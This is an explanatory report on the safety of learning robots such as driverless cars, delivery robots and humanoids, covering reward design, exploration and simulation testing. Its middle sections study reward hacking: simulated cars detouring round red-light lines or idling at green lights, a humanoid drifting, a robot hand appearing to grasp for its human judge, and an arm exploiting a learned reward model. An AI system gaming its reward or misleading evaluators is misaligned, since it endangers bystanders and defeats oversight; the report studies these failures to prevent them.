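# Safety of learning robots among people: how they fail, how they are limited and how they are tested

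## What learning robots are and where people meet them

A learning robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, moves under its own power and learns at least part of its behaviour from data or practice. Older robots follow only instructions written by a programmer. The public is most likely to meet driverless taxis, delivery robots on pavements, and humanoids, which have a head, a torso and arms and mostly walk on two legs. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) lists pavements, airports, hospitals and city centres among the places where robots already operate. Factory robots have mostly worked behind fences, near staff who know them, whereas passers-by on a pavement have not been briefed about the robots they meet.

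### From sensing to movement

Every such robot runs a loop. Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and joint sensors produce readings. Software turns the readings into an action, motors carry it out, the movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the loop repeats. In a learning robot, at least part of this software is a learned policy, a function from sensor readings to actions that is usually a neural network fitted to data or experience.

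*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small but complete example built in an open-source driving simulator. The policy takes in recent camera images, an overhead lidar view of the surroundings, readings from the car itself and a series of points along the lane. From these it computes throttle, brake and steering values 20 times a second. At 17 mph (27 km/h), a car travels about 38 cm between computations.

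Robots in the home can run slower control loops. Redwood, a policy for the home humanoid NEO, combines camera images, the user's spoken request, and the positions of and forces on the joints. According to the maker's own account, 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), it issues commands for walking, pelvis, arms and hands together about five times a second. A newer policy from the same company generates a short video of the task going well and then computes the movements that would produce that video. 1X (2026) reported in January that generating the video takes 11 seconds and computing the movements takes another second, for five seconds of action. The video and movements are all derived from a single starting image, so they don't account for a child who walks up after that image is taken, and something other than this policy would have to stop the robot.

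The alternative to a learned policy is a hand-written rule, such as "if anything is within two metres of the path ahead, brake". An engineer can read that rule, test it at 1.9 and 2.1 metres and know what the robot will do. But the rule makes the robot brake for a drifting plastic bag and not for a child running towards the path from three metres away. A policy fitted to many thousands of examples can learn to tell the bag from the child without anyone describing the difference, but nobody can simply read off why it brakes. What it has learned is spread across 1.36 million adjustable numbers in Kieto's small network and 160 million in Redwood.

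In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), robot-safety researcher Alexander Robey explains that fixed limits used to be enough because engineers could foresee most of the risks and have a robot shut down when it reached a preset limit. His co-author George Pappas gives an example of a danger that such limits miss. A robot arm may make the same movement when it pours hot water safely into a mug as when it pours it onto someone's hand.

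Robots in service mostly combine learned and programmed parts. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the driverless taxi business in the United States, uses learned models to turn sensor readings into a trajectory, a planned path through the next few moments. A separate layer of onboard software then checks the trajectory, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based" and says it tests plans against physical limits and traffic law. The system therefore does not divide neatly into a learned driver and a programmed checker.

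Waymo argues in the same post that a single network that turns raw pixels into steering commands is too opaque to trust. It has an interest in winning that argument, since Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that competitors increasingly rely on such networks.

### Two ways to learn to cross a street

Engineers have two main ways to train a policy for a delivery robot that has to cross a side street with no traffic lights.

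Imitation learning means training a policy to copy recorded human actions. Operators steer robots across such streets thousands of times, and the robots record their sensor readings and the operators' commands. Training then adjusts the network until it responds to given readings with roughly the command the operator gave, such as waiting while the van is close and going once it has passed. Researchers call the simplest form behavioural cloning. Kieto's policy learned this way from about 3.3 hours of demonstrations and then drove for hours without intervention, including on routes held back from training. However, the simulated road had no other traffic, which is most of what makes a street hard to cross.

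Copying is also limited because the policy learns only what operators did in the positions they got into. A robot that has stopped half a metre too far into the road may have no example to follow.

Reinforcement learning means training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. The robot, usually a simulated one at this stage, attempts the crossing repeatedly. A reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, might add points for reaching the far kerb and subtract many for touching a car. At first the robot's actions are close to random, and simulated cars often hit it. Attempts that happen to start just after a car has passed score better, so training makes the actions in them more likely. Eventually the policy waits for gaps, without anyone having demonstrated this. It may also learn to use gaps that the operators would have let go by, or to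 force cars to brake if the reward function does not subtract points for that.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can be used together. The driving-policy paper *SimWAM* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a refinement of imitation, because imitation limits a policy to demonstrated behaviour and rewards can train it directly to drive well. A variant called offline reinforcement learning needs no new trials, since it estimates from recordings which actions led to good results later. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) applied it to a large public set of driving data from Waymo and produced a more robust and more successful policy than the paper's best imitation policy, which had learned from the same recordings.

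### Where the learning takes place

Trial and error happens mainly in simulation, where a collision harms no one. Waymo uses reinforcement learning there, rewarding and penalising the simulated car, and Waymo (2026) mentions billions of virtual miles in the announcement of its newest simulator. When it opened its factory in California, 1X (2026) said that it trains with many simulations running in parallel. The delivery company Coco Robotics has its robots practise in a digital replica of a city before they encounter people on pavements, according to Jones (2026) in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*.

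Robots also learn in the real world under a person's supervision. 1X collected training data for Redwood with robots in its offices and in employees' homes, some of it while people steered the robots. Failed attempts help train the network to estimate such things as where the hand is, but only successful attempts teach it what to do. 1X also plans to collect data in customers' homes. If NEO cannot yet do a job, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset guides the robot through it. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that each session also improves the underlying model.

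Learning also continues between software releases, using data from the whole fleet. At Waymo, a program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the car's actions, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and puts it through a safety review. The company used to depend on recordings of human drivers. Its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover, so the policy increasingly learns from corrected versions of its own past driving.

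### Why the policy stays fixed on the road

Most learning robots in public places run a fixed policy between releases rather than changing with each trip. The developer trains the policy, tests it, freezes it and installs it on the robot.

The main reason is that a test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. A robot that changed its policy while in use would then be running an untested version. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, say that continuous learning is one of the features that are hard to assess with existing safety tests, and that current rules for robots suit it poorly. Another reason is that a robot's onboard computing power is limited. Waymo's full-size models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those.

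A frozen policy can still respond to new events. Kieto's network takes five successive frames as input, so it can react to change over time while its 1.36 million parameters stay fixed.

Companies vary in how clearly they confirm this. Waymo writes that it deploys an improved driver only once its safety framework has found no unreasonable risk. That cycle includes no step in which a car changes its own policy between rides, although Waymo does not explicitly rule this out. 1X is clearer about its humanoid, NEO. A company spokesperson, quoted in the January 2026 news article *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model*, explained that NEO does not learn a new task on the spot. The robot's video goes back to a central model, and the improved model then goes out to the robots.

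It is unclear from Coco Robotics' announcement (2026) whether its delivery robots learn while they operate. The company describes the same cycle of deployment, data collection and better models, but also advertises "real-time adaptability". That could mean that a fixed policy reacts to an unfamiliar street, or that the policy itself changes while the robot is out. Fixed policies are much more common.

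### Three kinds of public robot

As of October 2026, Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial service at the start of September (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In California, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the state regulator's data, and nearly half of the miles its cars now drive carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty cars matter to pedestrians too, because they weigh nearly as much as full ones. These are ordinary cars of around two tonnes, and they move at the speed of traffic.

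Delivery robots are wheeled boxes, far lighter and mostly slower. Serve Robotics had 2,000 in May, more than 500 of them in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). They run by themselves most of the time and request help from a remote human when they get stuck or somebody attacks them. Coco's newest model can also use streets and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 mph (21 km/h), which Jones describes as much faster than its pavement speed.

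Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two research firms that put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and 22,000, and an industry alliance that counted over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports another Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000. The counts differ partly because some include machines on wheels. Many shipped robots also do no work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand are working.

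How humanoid robots are used matters more for the safety of bystanders than how many there are. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% of humanoids work in entertainment and shows and 19% guide people in public spaces, while less than 18% work in manufacturing and logistics combined. More than half therefore work in front of an audience or among visitors.

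NEO, a home robot made by 1X, is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body. 1X puts its walking speed at about 1.4 metres per second, according to *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). The company says its factory can build 10,000 a year, and in April it planned to make the first customer shipments in 2026.

### How much harm each can do

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, severity and exposure, which people tend to mix up in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a moving car. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often and for how long people are in a position to be harmed.

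Kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed (½mv²), gives a first idea of how severe a collision would be. The masses below for the car and the delivery robot are round numbers for illustration, and the NEO figures come from its maker.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 2,000 kg | 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | about 58 kJ |
| Delivery robot on a pavement | 50 kg | 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | about 125 J |
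| The same robot on a street | 50 kg | 13 mph (5.8 m/s) | about 840 J |
| NEO, walking | 30 kg | 3.1 mph (1.4 m/s) | about 29 J |

The car has about 460 times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot on the pavement, mostly because it is heavier. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so going from 5 to 13 mph multiplies the small robot's energy by nearly seven. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, which also depends on the part of the body hit, the hardness of the surface and whether the person has room to be pushed away.

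A small robot can also do serious harm with very little energy of its own. Someone who trips over it falls with their full weight, which can break an old person's hip. If it rolls off the kerb and a driver brakes or swerves, the car's energy can injure someone. A humanoid can also fall over. Assuming a centre of mass at half its height, NEO would release up to about 250 J in a fall, more than eight times its kinetic energy while walking. Smartmania reports that NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, with a human steering it.

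Developers and regulators control much of this through the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and times in which a robot has approval to operate. Local authorities in the United States have limited the speed and weight of delivery robots and the streets they may use. As a rough equivalent in the home, NEO's maker blocks cooking at first, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. When Coco extended its robots' domain from pavements to bike lanes and roads, the hazards changed too. Roads have fewer pedestrians to trip and many more cars, and the robot carries several times the energy into any collision.

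## How a badly weighted reward teaches dangerous behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns about danger only through the points it loses. If the developer sets those penalties badly, training can work as intended and still produce a dangerous robot.

### What training maximises

At each step t, the reward function gives the robot a number, rₜ. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted sum of these numbers:

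J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

E is the average over all the ways an attempt could go, since the traffic behaves differently each time. The discount γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because good and bad outcomes are added into one sum, enough of a good outcome can make up for some of a bad one.

Driving rewards usually combine progress towards the destination, comfort, rule-following and a penalty for collisions, as *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) list every reward term for a simulated policy that they hope to put in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, about one every five seconds. It loses a little for harsh acceleration and up to 1 point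 for crossing a red light. At the strictest setting, it loses 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h), as many as it earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. A collision at that setting also ends the attempt, so the car misses the points it would have earned later.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 20 for taking a gap in traffic, nothing for waiting and a penalty of C for a collision. If the probability of a collision is p, taking the gap earns 20 − pC on average, which is positive when p is below 20/C. If C is 1,000, a fully trained policy takes any gap with a collision risk below 2%. A robot that took 100 gaps a day just under that limit would have about two collisions a day. The 2% limit follows from the reward and the penalty, which the developer may have chosen for other reasons, and isn't written anywhere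 in the software.

To make the robot refuse gaps with a collision risk above one in a million, C has to be 20 million. Even then, a fleet of 4,000 robots that each took 100 gaps a day at that limit would average one collision every two and a half days.

Such a large penalty is hard to learn from because the training algorithm has to estimate the risk from attempts. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, the true value of the gap is zero, and each update averages 10,000 attempts. About 99 updates in 100 contain no collision, so the gap appears to be worth 20 units. An update with one collision makes it appear to be worth −1,980. Training therefore pushes the policy slightly towards the gap for many updates, then sharply away from it after a collision. Reducing the typical error to 5 units would take about 16 million attempts.

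Early in training, most of the robot's attempts to move end in a collision, while standing still brings no penalty. Training therefore makes standing still more likely, and a robot that stands still never gets the experience it needs to learn to cross safely. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two driving methods whose only reward was −1 for a collision, and reports that one of them settled on speeds near zero. Another reward, with large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overcautious driving.

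Harsh treatment of collisions can also teach a robot to collide. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. When the first collision ended the attempt, a policy without the paper's extra safety term came to hit a pillar every time, possibly because the reward subtracts points at every step for distance from the goal, so an early crash stops the losses.

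### A crash ten seconds away

The discount weakens the penalty further. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away is 100 steps away, so it counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its penalty. If the robot earns its 20 units immediately and the crash comes ten seconds later, a C of 1,000 permits a risk of 5.5% instead of 2%.

The number of decisions per second matters as much as the discount itself. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with the same discount at 50 decisions a second, so a fall ten seconds away counts for 0.7% of its penalty. That may be acceptable for balance, since a stumble usually becomes a fall much sooner, but a car can enter a junction several seconds before the resulting collision. Raising γ to 0.999 at ten decisions a second would keep 90% of the penalty for a crash ten seconds away, but the training algorithm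 would then have to identify which of many more earlier actions caused each crash.

### What published rewards tolerated

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of arithmetic into a test. They reviewed 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, so the team got the missing details from the researchers who wrote the other nine.

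The first test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those the reward function scored the crashing car higher.

They then worked out how often a car could crash before the reward function scored driving no better than staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip, the break-even probability of success, p, satisfies

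G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For example, if parking scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing scores −900, p is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. With 10 km trips and crashes at the halfway point, driving would score better than parking on average as long as the car went more than 95 km between collisions.

Knox and colleagues compared the results with American crash statistics, including an estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as acceptable. These were research projects, and one was a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards. The drunk-driving figure is only a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

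A low collision penalty helps to get a car moving, and all eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *SEA-Nav* (2026) does something similar with a four-legged robot. At first the robot can usually continue after a collision. As it gets better at reaching its goal, collisions end the attempt more often, and the robot starts again from about two seconds before the impact.

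Published rewards can still look alarming on their own. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only those two numbers counted, a trip would be worth taking with up to a 62% chance of hitting someone. However, the paper's method also controls risk separately. The next section covers separate limits on expected harm.

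### Missing terms, wrong weights and loopholes

A collision penalty that is too low is a weighting error, and raising the penalty can fix it. Changing the weights does not help if the reward function leaves something out, or if it measures a proxy, a stand-in for the intended behaviour that the robot can satisfy without behaving that way.

Bora removed the penalty on waist movement from his humanoid's reward because he had taken his settings from a robot that turns in a different way. The waist twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. The training log still looked good, because the average reward rose and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases, against 5.3% for the corrected version. He eventually fixed the problem by giving the waist a target angle and rewarding the robot for matching it.

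Sisask and colleagues deliberately did not penalise the car for running stop signs, because their map does not distinguish them from yield signs. They watched 117 violations in a test simulator that does require stopping. In most, the car had nobody to give way to, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) includes a penalty that is easier to overlook. Its reward subtracts points when either the robot or the person it guides hits a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian. Without the penalty for the person's collisions, the robot could learn to squeeze past a lamp post and lead its owner into it.

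The reward for the indoor navigation policy in *The One RING* (2024) at first penalised collisions too lightly. They lowered the reward only by wasting time, since every step lost points. Adding an explicit penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. Bora found that his humanoid crept forward whenever its command was to stand still. Drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the maximum reward for obeying that command, so even a slight advantage in balance could make drifting earn more overall. At that speed a robot would reach someone standing a metre away in five seconds. A penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

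Weights do not always matter this much. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing them only slightly affected a planner's benchmark performance, while removing whole terms noticeably reduced it. But a benchmark with a limited number of scenarios can hardly distinguish a crash risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied a popular proxy reward for simulated driving that gives a car points for travelling at the "right" speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car collects points at every step. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. More training removed this behaviour in many of them, though the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

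In the Tartu simulation, a red light is modelled as a line across the lane, and the car loses points for crossing it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars drove around it on the wrong side of the road. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16% to this detour. A bigger penalty for crossing the line would have made the detour more advantageous. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, a term that Knox and colleagues consider unfair because the learning system has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

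Such a fault is much harder to identify in a deployed vehicle. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator has yet to determine why Waymo cars passed stopped school buses even after a software fix, so the violations cannot yet be attributed to one driving objective outweighing another.

### Replacing the sum

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the usual sum of terms with a simpler reward:

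rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the attempt and subtracts T, which is set at 1, from the reward. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car gains nothing by waiting at a green light. It also loses little by waiting for a safer gap, because it can still collect the points for the rest of the route. The resulting policy scored 64 on a simulated driving benchmark, 42 points more than the best-known policy trained on the older reward.

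This closes the traffic-light loophole but leaves the problem that Knox and colleagues found. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway keeps about 49 points, while a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that a car still learning to drive would not lose points overall by setting off.

*NoRD* (2026) trains a driving policy with a score that multiplies its progress, comfort and safety-margin terms by a factor for avoiding at-fault collisions. If a crash sets that factor to zero, the trip scores zero regardless of progress. When scores are averaged over many trips, however, faster progress can still outweigh a small risk of crashing. A plan that scores 0.9 without a crash but crashes 5% of the time averages 0.855, which beats a safe plan that scores 0.8.

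### Learning the reward from people

Developers can also show people pairs of driving clips, ask which is better and fit a reward function to the answers. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R is the total learned reward for a clip, and σ turns the difference between two clips' rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip 88%. Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the answers. The developer therefore doesn't have to specify a minimum safe distance for passing a cyclist.

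Asking people to compare clips helps much less with rare crashes. Almost everyone prefers the clip without a collision, and a reward difference of 20 points predicts that preference as well as a difference of 20 million. The answers therefore show that crashing is worse, but they barely constrain the crash penalty C, which determines how much risk the policy takes.

Human judgments can also contain loopholes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a case from 2017 in which a robot hand learned to make the person judging it think it was grasping an object. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found two weaknesses in a driving score based on human ratings. The score checked the planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path could wander in between, and it counted only the most favourable match among up to three rated paths.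 For training, the paper checks the path every second and combines the ratings using fixed weights. Preference data does not always come from people. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an automatic evaluator produced it.

A learned reward can make a robot both more successful and more error-prone. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scored camera images of each attempt. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. Training with the reward model raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, the arm succeeded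 in 20% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10%.

The reward model looked accurate overall because most failures were attempts in which the arm achieved very little, and those are easy to recognise. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, little better than chance. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with openings of both correct and wrong drawers.

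Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training. They score the untrained policy's attempts and look for any type of failure that scores higher than the attempts it could replace, since training will make that failure more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies. Their fix is to re-render the images with every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real arm, this reduced wrong-drawer openings to 10.8% and kept success at 18.3%.

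## Training by trial and error without harming people

A reward function can score only what the robot does. If a delivery robot always lets vans pass first, it collects no evidence about what happens when it goes first. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results the robot cannot yet predict. Most methods either draw each action at random from a range that narrows during training or add random noise to the action currently estimated to be best.

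A robot that makes ten decisions a second and chooses one in a hundred of them at random will take a random action every ten seconds on average. In an empty car park, the worst result may be a scratched bumper, but near someone waiting at the kerb, the robot may turn towards them, and training penalises the turn only after the collision. Developers normally switch off this random exploration before release, but the robot still has to explore somewhere before then.

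### A real car with a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a 500 kg two-seat electric Renault by trial and error on a real road. Using a single camera, the car had to stay in its lane along 250 metres of private road. The reward was forward speed. A trial ended when the car exceeded 10 km/h or when the safety driver took over because the car had left the lane and could not recover. At 10 km/h the empty car has about 1.9 kJ of kinetic energy, a thirtieth of that of a two-tonne car at 17 mph.

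The software explored by adding noise to the policy's commands. At each step the noise kept part of its previous value and gained a new random amount, so the car drifted more than it jerked. With the settings that worked best in the team's simulator, the typical deviation comes to about 0.44 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, but the team adjusted the noise for the real car. More noise exposes a policy to more situations but makes the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

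The car travelled an average of 7 metres before the driver had to step in when it acted at random, and 23 metres when it drove straight ahead. The best policy, which worked from a compressed summary of each camera image, drove the whole 250 metres without help after 11 trials and 15 minutes of training. A policy that learned from the raw pixels needed 35 trials, which averaged 8.5 metres each, and the driver had to intervene once in its final test.

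The safety driver also had to put the car back in the middle of the lane after every trial, which took about ten seconds. An "undo" command deleted trials that had ended for some other reason, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. Without it, the policy would have learned to avoid whatever it was doing when the other car appeared.

This worked because the road was short and nearly empty and the car drove slowly. In the second a driver might need to react, a car travels 2.8 metres at 10 km/h and 14 metres at 50 km/h. Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so it learns less from each kilometre.

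### Practising in simulation

Most developers now do this trial and error in a simulator instead. They model the robot's surroundings and the robot itself, including the mass of each part and the strength of each motor, then run many copies at once. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) trained a policy for the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, on 4,096 simulated copies that crossed stairs and stepping stones. With that many copies, one hour of simulated time gives the policy 171 days of practice.

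The next step is domain randomisation, in which the developer varies the simulator's settings between trials because nobody knows the real values exactly. If ξ stands for one set of settings, training looks for the policy with the highest reward averaged over all of them:

maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ]

J_ξ(π) is the expected reward of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ. A policy that relies on one exact friction value will do badly under most settings, so training favours policies that work across a range of them. If the real world falls within that range, the policy should work there too.

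Developers vary the robot's sensors as well as its body and the ground. *Walk the PLANC* varies friction between 0.4 and 1.0, along with the robot's mass and centre of mass. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) adds errors, typically of two degrees, to the joint positions its policy receives. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) pushes the simulated robot, occasionally cuts the power of a joint and blanks out parts of the depth-camera image. Delays also matter, because a delivery robot at 13 mph travels 58 cm in a tenth of a second, and a policy trained without that delay would start to brake that much too late.

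Choosing the ranges takes judgment, because a narrow range may leave out the real floor's friction, while a very wide one can make a policy clumsy everywhere by forcing it to allow for floors the robot will never walk on. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) varies static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, a far wider range than in *Walk the PLANC*.

Before using a real robot, some teams try the policy in a second simulator with different physics software. *AdaptManip* (2026) did this with a policy for lifting and carrying boxes, then ran it on a physical G1 without further tuning. Changing simulators can expose a fragile policy. Sisask and colleagues found that their driving policies steered too much or too little in a second simulator, and so made no meaningful progress until training included hidden variations of up to 10% in how the car responded to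 steering and acceleration.

### A billion kilometres of self-play

A driving simulator also needs other road users. In self-play, copies of the policy control them, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple that used this method with a simulator called Gigaflow.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians, and is trained without any human driving data. Every road user gets its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. A few occasionally fail to see other vehicles or brake hard for no reason.

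Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. The simulated cars still could not merge reliably after 3 million km of training, but all of them could after 90 million km.

The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. One used hand-designed routes, and the other two were based on recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best previous result on each, although the earlier systems had been built for those tests. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The developers judged only five of these avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car or to scenarios that began with a collision already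 under way. These are the developers' own judgments, but they released videos of the incidents.

In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures come from very different conditions, so they don't show that the policy is nearly four times as safe. The team reduced the random disturbances for this test, let the cars make decisions more often and set every road user to prioritise safety. The policy was also driving among careful copies of itself, whereas the human figure includes crashes involving drunk drivers and icy roads.

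The paper acknowledges that none of this took place on a real road. The training also leaves out most of perception, because the policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers. According to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any on-board sensors could supply this information.

Sisask and colleagues trained their Tartu policies in much the same way. On one set of test routes, the better of their policies scored 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow's. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and received far less training, so this does not refute the original result. They concluded that their policies collided too often for real roads. Other groups are trying to close the perception gap. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains directly on simulated camera images. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as part of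 how the company trains its autonomous lorries, but that is a vendor's account.

### A humanoid that gets up again

Walking policies have moved from simulators to real machines more often than self-play driving has. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to walk, run and get up after a fall. During training, they varied the mass of the robot's base by up to 3 kg and that of its limbs by up to 20%, and they included a delay in their motor model. The simulator also helped the fallen robot get up early in training, then withdrew this help as the policy improved.

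The policy then ran on Tiangong 3.0, a full-size humanoid weighing 64.5 kg, with no further training on the robot. The robot walked, ran, got up from various fallen positions and resumed walking after falls. The paper also reports a 96.8% success rate for getting up, but that figure comes from a comparison of training variants and shouldn't be read as the physical robot's success rate.

In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran simulator-trained walking policies on three different humanoids, indoors and outdoors. One of them, Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1, walked on stage in front of the public.

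These results show that robots can keep their balance and follow commands after learning in simulation, but they provide little evidence about the safety of bystanders. The Tiangong policy receives the commanded velocity, its own previous action and measurements of the robot's body, but no camera image. Its reward includes nothing about people nearby. If someone knelt to help the fallen robot, the policy could not detect them, and the robot could swing an arm into them as it got up. To prevent this, another part of the system would have to keep the robot still.

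### Where simulators go wrong

Researchers call the remaining mismatch the sim-to-real gap, and part of it comes from inaccurate physics in the simulator. *AGILE* (2026) lists inaccurate models of motors and of contact with the ground among the main causes of failure during the development of its humanoid policies. Some policies also commanded movements too aggressive for real motors. The team solved these problems with more randomisation and penalties for abrupt movement, but judged the results on hardware only by watching the robots.

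Braking on ice is an example of what can happen outside the training range. If friction alone limits braking, a robot travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 13 mph, that is 1.7 metres when μ is 1.0 and 4.3 metres when it is 0.4. On ice with a μ of 0.1, it is 17 metres, which is more room than a policy trained only between 0.4 and 1.0 has had to leave at that speed.

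A policy trained with simplified physics can still work on a real robot. In *Embrace Collisions*, Zhuang and Zhao (2025) criticise earlier humanoid research for assuming that only the feet, and sometimes the hands, touch anything. They trained their own policy in a simulator with simplified body shapes, and it could still make a real robot roll on the floor and get up.

Sensor errors are harder to imitate with random noise. A real depth camera may misread the same glass door in every frame, so a policy cannot remove the error by averaging frames. *Now You See That* (2026) argues that ordinary simulation benchmarks miss such problems. For their own benchmark, the researchers trained a neural network to make simulated depth images resemble real ones. They used this network only for testing, so that no policy could train on the same artificial faults.

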